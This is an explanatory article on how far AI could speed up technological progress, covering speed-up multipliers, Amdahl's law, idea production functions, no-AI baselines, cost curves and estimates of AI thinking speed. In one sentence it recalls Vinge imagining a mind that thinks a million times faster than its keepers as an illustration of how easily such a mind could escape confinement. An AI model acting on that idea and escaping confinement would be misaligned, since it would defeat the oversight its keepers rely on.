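# How much AI would speed up technological progress: multipliers, baselines and timelines for biotechnology, fusion and space

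## What a speed-up multiplier measures

Forecasters use a speed-up multiplier to express how much artificial intelligence (AI) would accelerate technological progress. It is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate if people had done the research without AI. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference, while a multiplier of 10 means one year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken ten. The phrase "a century in a decade" describes a multiplier of 10.

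Experts disagree widely about the size of the effect. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts the work of two growth economists. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. Charles Jones has explored, as a thought experiment, a world in which AI lifts economic growth to perhaps 10% a year. Much of the gap arises because Acemoglu considers AI taking over existing tasks from workers, while Jones considers AI producing new ideas.

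Once a laboratory uses AI, researchers can observe only one half of the ratio, the rate of progress with AI. The other half has to come from a forecast of how the technology would develop if people did the research without AI. This forecast is called the no-AI baseline. Forecasters can count progress along it in baseline years, so a team that does in one calendar year what people alone would have done in three has made three baseline years of progress. Errors in the baseline carry over into the predicted date. If two forecasters agree on a multiplier of 5, but one expects a new kind of battery in 20 years without AI and the other expects it in 60, their dates with AI are still eight years apart.

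"Without AI" also needs a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to their scenario *AI 2027*, define an "AI R&D progress multiplier" for a company that develops AI. It is the number of weeks of work on algorithms, without any AI system from after 2024, that would match one week with such systems. Older systems are therefore available on both sides of the comparison. Neither side may add much computing hardware, so the multiplier covers only better software. They attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in the computation used for training, and estimate that when the software multiplier is high, AI progress as a whole speeds up about half as much.

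### Thinking speed, research effort, progress and dates

Arguments about AI and technology often slide between four quantities:

- *Thinking speed* is how much faster one AI system does a piece of cognitive work than a skilled person.
- *Research effort* is the number of researchers, human or AI, weighted by how much each contributes.
- The *rate of progress* is how fast the technology improves, and it is what the multiplier compares.
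- The *arrival date* is when one particular technology exists.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's "superhuman coder", an imagined AI system that programs as well as a company's best engineer, shows how much the first three can differ. The definition requires that the company can run 30 such agents for every human researcher it employs, and that each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Speed is measured by finished tasks because a system could produce text 30 times as fast as a person and still lose most of the advantage to false starts. Together, the extra agents and extra speed provide 900 times the coding effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the coding stage of a research project then goes about 100 times faster. They estimate a progress multiplier of only 5, because people still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose the next experiment.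 They call the 5 a guess, but neither the 30 nor the 900 is a forecast of progress.

The same confusion arises when people measure how much AI helps them in their own jobs. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between the time saved on old tasks (those of a typical day before AI), the time saved on new tasks (those people choose once they have AI), and the gain in value. A programmer who now makes ten small tools a week, each of which would have taken days by hand, saves an enormous amount of time on new tasks but gains little value if the tools are hardly worth having. A multiplier for progress is much more like the gain in value than the time saved on new tasks.

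Predicting when a technology will arrive also requires an estimate of how difficult it is to develop. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, notes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, however clever the developer. Even if we knew that economic growth would rise tenfold, we could not infer whether people would be able to upload their brains by a given year. Epoch AI proposes instead to define one technology concretely, specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimate how long they would need to develop it. It found almost nobody making estimates this way.

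### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. People spend 40 of them thinking and the other 60 building equipment, running experiments and waiting for permits. If AI does the thinking 10 times faster, the 40 weeks shrink to 4 and the other 60 stay the same. The project then takes 64 weeks, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 60 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.67 times.

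This is Amdahl's law. For a share *p* of the work that goes *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and however large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − p). The part that does not speed up is the bottleneck.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
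| 95% | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI is already fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up in the first row. Finding ways for AI to shorten more of the steps helps more, because that means moving down a row.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument, without equations, about machines with many processors (Amdahl 1967). He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on housekeeping, which had to happen in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to academic research. His bottlenecks include legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and he thinks AI currently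 improves almost none of them.

People who work under a bottleneck also change how they spend their time. METR (2026) considers researchers who now produce eight times as much code. If code is worth little without the work that accompanies it, they will have moved the hours they saved to that work. Since they then spend less time coding, coding must have become at least 23 times faster for their output to rise eightfold, and neither figure measures how much faster their research has become.

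Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of work, and the optimists' best reply is that AI could change the list. Under the law, a hundredfold gain in coding could make research five times faster only if coding had taken about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their fivefold estimate differently. With code so quick to write, a company could lend all its computers to the most urgent team for a while, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before an experiment starts, so the project would need less of the slow step. Agrawal and colleagues go further in their algebra. They treat the productivity of science as a product of four terms, for generating questions, ideas and designs and for testing, so doubling any term doubles the whole. That fits a case in which AI picks better things to test, while Amdahl's law fits one in which AI only picks the same things sooner. Agrawal and colleagues still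 expect weak stages to hold science back, and the economist Benjamin Jones has built a model of research around such bottlenecks.

Speed-ups also combine differently for sequential steps than for parallel fields. If the steps that take up half of a project's time become 10 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.82 times faster. If two fields each contribute half of all progress and one becomes 10 times faster, total progress becomes 5.5 times faster, because the faster field does not have to wait for the slower one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this point to argue that technology as a whole could advance rapidly even if medicine did not advance at all.

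### Turning a multiplier into a date

Suppose a technology is 40 baseline years away and AI brings a multiplier of 5 after the first five years. Those five years pass at the ordinary pace, leaving 35 baseline years of progress. At five baseline years per calendar year, that takes 7 more years, so the technology arrives after 12 years.

Now suppose that 8 of those 35 years consist of steps that nothing can shorten, such as watching whether a material degrades. Only 27 years shrink, to 5.4. The technology arrives in year 5 + 5.4 + 8 = 18.4. With *B* baseline years to go, a multiplier *m* that starts in year *t*, and *F* fixed years after that,

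arrival year = t + F + (B − t − F)/m

An infinite multiplier would bring the date forward only to year 13. The starting year also matters a good deal, because with a multiplier of 5, each year's delay before AI begins to help pushes the arrival back by 0.8 years.

A forecaster can easily count the same delay twice here. The 5 in the second calculation applies only to the work that AI can compress. The average multiplier for all the work that remained in year 5 is 35/13.4, or 2.6. A forecaster whose multiplier of 5 already allows for slow tests should not add another eight years for them. It is not always clear whether a published multiplier applies to all the remaining work or only to the part that AI can compress.

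A multiplier can also change over time. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people alone would most likely need about 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI system that does all AI research better than the best human. The multiplier is 5 at the start and 25 at the end. The work would take 0.8 years at a constant 5 and 0.16 years at a constant 25. Their simulation raises the multiplier as the work progresses and allows for uncertainty about the 4 years, and its median result is 0.3 years.

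### How long one project takes, and how many finish each year

A laboratory runs projects that take six years each, two for design and four for testing. It starts and finishes ten projects a year. AI then makes design 10 times faster, so each project takes 4.2 years, which is 1.43 times faster than before. The same staff can also design ten times as many projects, and if there is room to test them all, the laboratory will finish a hundred a year. The speed-up is therefore 1.43 if measured by the time each project takes and 10 if measured by the number finished per year, and both figures are correct. If testing capacity only triples, the speed-up in projects finished per year falls to 3, though each project still takes 4.2 years.

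Which figure matters depends on why the technology is taking so long. If one project in fifty succeeds, ten projects a year produce a success every five years on average, and a hundred a year produce two successes a year, though the first still takes 4.2 years. Running more projects helps a great deal when the difficulty is finding one that works, but much less when each project has to build on the results of the one before. Three successive projects take 12.6 years instead of 18, no matter how many others run alongside them.

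Trammell (2026) finds the same pattern inside AI research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Training runs consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. These delays may matter less for the economy as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a fixed lag of a few years between a surge in research effort and the resulting technology would delay the surge in progress without cancelling it.

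### The idea production function

To get from research effort to a rate of progress, economists use an idea production function. Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology already reached. For a whole economy, the usual proxy is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined labour and capital. *S* is research effort. The constant α sets the scale, but the argument depends on the exponents.

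The duplication penalty, λ, is an exponent that determines how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because some of the added researchers repeat what others are doing. At λ = 0.75, a value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times the effort gives about thirty times the rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such exponents as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input when the other inputs are held constant.

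Progress gets harder as technology advances, presumably because people find the easy ideas first, and β measures how much harder. Doubling *A* halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain if β = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β = 2. Steady progress therefore requires ever more research. If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ/β is one half, effort growing by 4% a year supports technology growing by 2%. Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys the methods for measuring it.

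The two exponents take effect at different times. A sudden hundredfold jump in research effort immediately raises the rate of progress, though by less than a hundredfold because of the duplication penalty. But *A* then climbs faster than it would have, which brings the growth rate back down unless effort keeps rising. A lasting multiplier therefore requires the number of AI researchers to keep growing, because a one-off increase produces only a temporary burst of progress.

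Trammell objects to how forecasters extrapolate the function, because a constant λ implies that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements have to go through rounds of design and testing. He argues that a field can absorb only so much research effort at any moment, and that this limit rises only as people invent better ways to divide the work. Human research has probably seldom come near the limit, but a population of AI researchers that grew a thousandfold might. Hardly anyone has tried to measure where the limit is.

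## Technological progress without AI

Forecasters can also use the idea production function to set a no-AI baseline, by projecting the number of human researchers and calculating the technological progress they would produce. Others extrapolate the past improvement of one technology, such as the falling price of solar panels, or ask specialists what they expect. Each method assumes that some past pattern will continue, and changing that assumption can add centuries to the estimated time people would need without AI.

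### How much research steady progress takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. They found that research effort had risen substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity had fallen sharply.

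Research effort in the American economy rose roughly twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet growth in total factor productivity stayed level or declined. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which reviews the controversy, quotes a summary figure that research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

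Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, shows the same pattern in a single technology. Chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

We can use these figures to estimate β, the exponent for rising difficulty. If the growth rate has not changed, S^λ and A^β must have risen by the same factor. From 1971 to 2010 chip density doubled about 19.5 times, a rise of about 740,000-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold. With λ = 1, β is ln 18 / ln 740,000, or about 0.2. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports the same value for chips, about 3 for the whole economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips needed many more researchers, but their β is low because density rose far more than research effort did.

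"Harder" here means harder to improve by a given percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the work of Bloom and colleagues, questions why that should be the benchmark. The objection has some merit for chips because, by the arithmetic above, a researcher in 2010 added about 40,000 times as much density as one in 1971, even though the percentage gain was smaller. It is much weaker for the whole economy because, as Jones points out, even equal absolute steps in productivity become harder to achieve when β is 3. Percentages are also the natural unit for a multiplier, which compares growth rates.

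Economists disagree about the cause. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers have to study longer before they can add anything new. Another is that ideas lack real competition and science has generally become rigid. If the second explanation is right, reforms could speed up human research without AI and so raise the baseline.

### Steady growth, and research that stops growing

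The idea production function implies that technology's steady growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Technology grows at the rate α S^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if S^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. S^λ grows at λ times the rate of research effort, S, and A^β grows at β times the rate of technology, A.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rounds this to 4% and uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives technology growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

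The value of λ is an assumption, but the steady baseline hardly depends on it. With λ = 1, the same historical data imply β = 3.1 and growth of 1.29%. The data constrain the ratio of the two exponents much better than they constrain either one. This helps with forecasting the effect of slow, steady growth in human research, but less with the sudden jump in research effort that AI might bring, because the immediate effect of a jump depends on λ alone.

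Now suppose that research effort stops growing and stays at today's level. In the equation, A^β then rises by the same amount every year, so

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β g t)^(1/β)

where *g* is the initial growth rate. With β = 2.4, *g* = 1.25% and *t* = 100 years, the bracket equals 4, and 4^(1/2.4) is about 1.8. Technology improves 1.8-fold in a century instead of 3.5-fold. At the steady rate, people would have made that much progress in about 46 years. Growth has halved after 33 years, and by the end of the century it is down to 0.31% a year.

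The same equation covers slower growth in research effort and an outright decline. Every row below starts from growth of 1.25% a year.

| Yearly change in research effort | Technology after 100 years | First 50 years' progress, in years at the steady rate | First 100 years' progress, in years at the steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 3.5-fold | 50 | 100 |
| +2% | 2.4-fold | 39 | 69 |
| 0% | 1.8-fold | 31 | 46 |
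| −1% | 1.6-fold | 27 | 38 |

The multiplier can depend heavily on which row is used as the baseline. Suppose AI helps people achieve the full 3.5-fold improvement in ten years. On the steady baseline, they would have needed 100 years without AI, so the multiplier is 10. With constant research effort, they would have needed about 640 years, so the multiplier is about 64. But if we compare growth rates during the decade on this same baseline, the multiplier is only about 11, because progress without AI would have barely begun to slow. Comparing the time needed and comparing growth rates give the same multiplier only when the baseline is steady. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* fixes the baseline by defining its "century" as one in which the number of researchers keeps growing at the average rate of the past century.

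### Why human research may slow down

That definition is generous to human researchers, if Jones is right about where past growth came from. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, and 1.3 to TFP. He then splits the 1.3 points for TFP:

- 0.7 came from the rising share of the workforce doing research.
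- 0.3 came from better use of existing workers and resources, partly because employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans.
- 0.3 came from population growth.

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, because years of schooling and the share of workers in research both have upper limits. Once the other sources of growth run out, Jones's framework implies long-run growth of 0.3% a year instead of 2%. He calls the accounting a back-of-the-envelope exercise. It assumes a value for the overall returns to scale, and he suspects that official figures undercount research, for instance by leaving out most of the work of starting a new firm. The accounting also suggests that some of the growth in a 1.25% baseline came from using old technology better rather than from new technology.

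The slowdown may have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, it fell only from 3.2% a year in 1991–2003 to 3.0% afterwards, though it is unclear how much Chinese research was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up. With the same values of λ and β, research employment growth of 3.0% a year gives steady technology growth of 0.94% a year, and the American rate of 2.1% gives 0.66%.

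Human research could also expand a lot without AI. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers. Jones thinks economic development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply that number by three or even seven, which he estimates could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, so removing the barriers they face would expand research further. A no-AI baseline has to include these gains.

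Over longer periods, the size of the population matters more. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) notes that women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant. In his model, a constant population still produces endless progress, at an ever slower rate, but if the population shrinks at a constant rate, knowledge approaches a ceiling. He calculates that if the population fell by 1% a year, living standards would end up only 60 to 90% above today's. The parameters in the table give a similar ceiling for technology, at slightly less than double its present level, so all future progress would amount to about 54 years at the steady rate.

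This hardly affects a forecast of the next 20 years, because the share of people in research can rise while the population falls, but it matters a great deal for a technology that is 200 years away on the steady baseline. If the population shrank by 1% a year, people alone might never develop that technology, and if AI did, its progress could not be expressed as a finite number of baseline years.

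### Baselines that accelerate

The long historical record suggests a very different baseline, in which growth can accelerate. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) argued that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology in turn supports more people. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by *k*%. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λk − β), so it rises over time whenever λk exceeds β. With the modern values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, *k* would have to exceed 3.2 for growth to accelerate.

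Kremer also looked at small, isolated populations. The people of Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, and those of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer took this as a possible sign that knowledge can decay, but thought such decay mattered little for the world as a whole.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to estimates of world output over the last twelve thousand years. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. No real economy can do that, so the model must fail before then, but it shows how much a baseline can change when the forecaster extends the acceleration instead of the recent growth rate.

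The accelerating baseline is hard to defend as a description of progress without AI. American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. Families also now have fewer children as countries grow richer, which breaks Kremer's loop, so something else would have to supply the extra researchers. AI is the obvious candidate, but a baseline that relied on it would include the effect that the multiplier is supposed to measure.

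### Cost curves for single technologies

For a technology that is already on sale, a forecaster can leave out the researchers and extrapolate the price trend. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and the two laws give the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when the growth rate of production changes. A baseline that uses Wright's law therefore also needs a forecast of production without AI.

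Rates of progress vary widely between technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, and the cost of nuclear power has generally risen two- or threefold since the first commercial plants. But the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

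To test how far such trends can be trusted, Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the position of past forecasters. They took cost records for 53 technologies, hid the later years, extended the earlier trend and compared the result with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year adds the usual change plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If the shocks are independent, with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, a forecast *τ* years ahead has an error variance of

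K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term represents accumulated future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates at long range because the effect of a small error in the slope grows every year. If *K* is 10% and the trend is estimated from 20 yearly changes, one standard error is a factor of about 1.5 after 10 years and about 3.7 after 50. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that persist from one year to the next, which widens the long-range errors further. With that adjustment, the model described the actual errors well across many technologies and horizons. For solar modules, it gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

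Using Wright's law instead does not remove the error. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several such laws on a similar set of technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line with the forecasting horizon, at about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster. Farmer and Lafond consider the two laws roughly tied, and criticise the statistical model behind the test because it does not let shocks accumulate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overpredicts or underpredicts, the other usually does the same by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

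Cost curves also require a price history, so they can't be used to forecast the price of electricity from commercial fusion plants before such plants exist. Predicting when the first working machine will be built is a different problem from predicting the price of later ones, and forecasters mostly rely on expert judgement for it. Farmer and Lafond warn that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the answer. Their example is the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which forecasts underestimated by a factor of roughly three for several decades. This shows that experts can err in the same direction for a long time. However, it is only one example, and people already knew how to build nuclear plants, so it doesn't establish the typical error in a 50-year forecast of an invention.

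### Baselines once researchers use AI

Extending a field's old trend can understate AI's effect, because progress might have slowed without AI. Suppose a field was advancing by 3% a year and would have slowed to 2.5% without AI. If AI raises the rate by a fifth, the field still advances by 3%, and a forecaster who extends the old trend will conclude that AI made no difference, when the true multiplier is 1.2. Using the latest years to estimate the baseline is also a mistake, because those years already include AI's contribution. AI may also draw money and talented people away from other fields, leaving their human research effort smaller than it would have been without AI.

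Bloom and colleagues' measure, which divides progress by the effective number of researchers, has the same problem. If that number leaves out AI systems, a field that relies on them will appear to have reversed the long decline in research productivity, even if new ideas in the field are as hard to find as ever.

One remedy is to estimate the baseline only from years before AI could have had much effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition similarly excludes AI systems from after 2024. But the baseline must then be extrapolated one year further each year, and its error grows as a result.

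## How much faster than people AI systems can think and work

Estimates of progress with AI usually start from how fast each AI system thinks and how many run at once. Writers have put the thinking speed anywhere from about 10 to a million times that of humans. The range is wide mainly because some writers reason from the speed of electronic components and others from the speed of actual language models.

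### From Solomonoff to Hanson

An early mathematical version of the argument relied on numbers more than speed. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would shorten it again. Let *c* be the size of the whole community relative to the human one, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on machines. His equations are

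dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

where A is 0.173, so that a community of constant size doubles *x* every four years.

For any positive *R*, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff imagined spending $10 million a year when machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million. *R* is then 0.1, and *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of the budget, it would still take only about 21 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. He suggested that a scientific community 100 times as large might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year.

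In terms of the idea production function, he had set λ to 1 and β to 0. The infinity remains even with some added difficulty, as long as β is smaller than λ. That condition holds for chip density but apparently not for the economy as a whole.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) compared human thought with natural selection, which tests a design by letting the animal live or die. People can imagine the outcome instead, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected an equally large change from machines that could run these imagined trials even faster. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that differs only in speed. To show how easily such a mind could escape confinement, he imagined one that thought a million times as fast as its keepers, but he did not offer that number as a forecast. He also doubted that speed mattered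 most, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years and human-level AI systems take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed grows without limit within four years. This only works if the whole cycle speeds up along with the thinking. If each generation of chips initially takes a year to design and always takes a year to build and test, successive doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, approaching one year, so progress approaches twice its original speed.

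Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his passage saying that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations that typically run about a thousand times as fast as people. Extra speed can be bought in that economy, because running an emulation twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware.

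The argument for such large numbers is based on hardware speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for a reading group, says that computer components run ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals travel about two million times as fast between them as between neurons. But a mind would gain the full ten million only if the computer needed no more consecutive steps than the brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that computing whether a neuron fires is unlikely to take well over a thousand transistor operations in a row. A thousand steps would reduce the speedup to 10,000, Bostrom's lower figure. That estimate assumes circuits designed for the job, however, and language models run on hardware that works very differently.

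### What sets the speed of a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. It produces them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, from memory. Speed therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

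In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean (2025) works through an example with 1,000 chips of a kind he expects in 2027. Each chip can move 720 terabytes of data a second. The AI model in the example has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

In the cheap arrangement, each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 copies at once. In each round, the chip fetches the parameters once and produces one token for every copy. It also fetches the stored records of what the copies have read and written so far, which add 11 terabytes and bring the total to 16. The chip completes 45 rounds a second, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second. In the fast arrangement, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. Together they move 7,200 terabytes a second and need about 5.3 terabytes a round, so each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second, provided the links between the chips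 don't slow them down.

| Arrangement of the same 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Fast | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster therefore costs 93% of the total output.

Better hardware eases the trade-off but is expensive. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, has about 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, but it holds only 44 gigabytes. Storing Dean's model alone would take 114 of these chips, at two to three million dollars each, and the copies' records would need more. Shrinking the model also helps, because there is less data to fetch. Dean expects average speed to rise from 230 tokens a second in early 2027 to 430 by the end of that year, partly because he expects models to shrink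 from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can affect how quickly they answer as much as the hardware does. A model that generates 100 tokens a second, with eight reasoning tokens for every answer token, produces 4,500 words a minute, but on average only 500 of them are part of the answer.

### Why words per minute mislead

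Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that AI could already write 20 times as fast as people. It compared the 800 words a minute of ChatGPT Turbo, an early fast version of OpenAI's chatbot, with the 40 that people typically write. The multiple depends heavily on which human activity is used for comparison. The table below uses 40 words a minute for writing, roughly 240 for silent reading and 600 for thinking, where Dean assumes a rate of ten words a second.

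| AI output | Words per minute | Against writing | Against reading | Against thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Turbo | 800 | 20× | 3.3× | 1.3× |
| 100 tokens/s (Dean's assumption for 2024) | 4,500 | 113× | 19× | 7.5× |
| 230 tokens/s (Dean's forecast for early 2027) | 10,350 | 259× | 43× | 17× |
| 430 tokens/s (Dean's forecast for late 2027) | 19,350 | 484× | 81× | 32× |

The two rows for 2027 are forecasts from April 2025 and assume chips that did not exist then, so they can't replace measured speeds.

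The right comparison for research is speed of thinking, but nobody can measure thinking in words. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss the argument that people process far more information than they can communicate, while computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. If so, counting written words badly understates how much a person thinks. The figure of ten words a second is a convention for converting tokens into a speed.

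The comparison also leaves out reading, where AI systems have a larger lead. A model can process the tokens of a text it is given in parallel because they are already written. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books within seconds, while a person needs about six hours for a book of 90,000 words. Research that is mostly searching the literature should therefore speed up much more than research that is mostly working out a long argument.

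Even if we could measure an AI system's thinking speed perfectly, we would not know how fast it does research, because some thoughts achieve much more than others. A mathematician may spend a week finding one line of a proof. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this problem by counting finished tasks for their superhuman coder, but speed measured this way depends on the task. A system might summarise a field 500 times as fast as an expert but never solve a particular research problem, so its speed on that problem would be zero.

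### The speeds in recent forecasts

Recent forecasters assume much lower speeds than Bostrom or Hanson did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes 10 to 100 times human speed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human speed in September 2027, and 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed in October.

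We can check these numbers against Dean's hardware forecast. His table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human thinking speed by his convention. Multiplying copies by speed gives 19 million, the same as in the scenario, which has fewer copies running faster. However, his summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which multiplies to 50 million. These two results from the same forecast differ by a factor of about two and a half, which suggests that the "57" is only a rough estimate.

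The scenario's total is still enormous. In one month, the copies do

330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

of thinking. Over a year, that would come to about 19 million person-years. Planned Obsolescence cites an estimate that about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, a broader group than researchers alone. One company would have nearly as much research labour as the whole world, all of it working on AI.

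The figure of 1.6 million could be too low, depending on what a person-year means. If the multiplier of 57 compares speed during working hours, the copies gain a further advantage by never stopping. A person who works 2,000 hours a year is working less than a quarter of the time, so a month of the copies' work would equal almost 7 million years of ordinary employment. However, algorithmic progress in the scenario speeds up only about 50 times, because experiments need computing power that the copies cannot produce by thinking.

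### Speed and numbers are not interchangeable

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed treats 57 copies at human speed as equal to one copy at 57 times human speed. For some work, such as checking 57 separate programs, the two do finish at the same time. But if each step of an argument depends on the one before, the single fast copy finishes 57 times faster than a person, while the 57 slower copies may finish no sooner than a person would. At 57 times human speed, a copy gets 4.75 years of consecutive thought in a month, and running 330,000 copies does not increase that.

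The duplication penalty lets us put a number on the difference, but only after we decide whether it applies to speed. Take 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed, with λ = 0.75. If speed escapes the penalty, they make progress at

10 × 1,000^0.75 ≈ 1,780

times the rate of one person working alone. If it does not, we have to treat them as 10,000 ordinary researchers, and the result is 10,000^0.75 = 1,000. The two answers differ by a factor of s^(1−λ), where *s* is the speed. For *AI 2027*'s 57 times, that factor is about 2.7.

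Speed can be exempted from diminishing returns because a faster research community does the same work in less time. If 1,000 people would have made a certain amount of progress in ten years, despite duplicating some work, the same people working ten times as fast should make it in one. This holds only if everything runs faster, including the experiments. If results still arrive once a month, researchers do ten times as much thinking between results with nothing new to go on, and much of it will probably go over the same ground. Speed then has diminishing returns too, so 1,780 suits mathematics better than chemistry, where the figure may be closer to 1,000 or below it.

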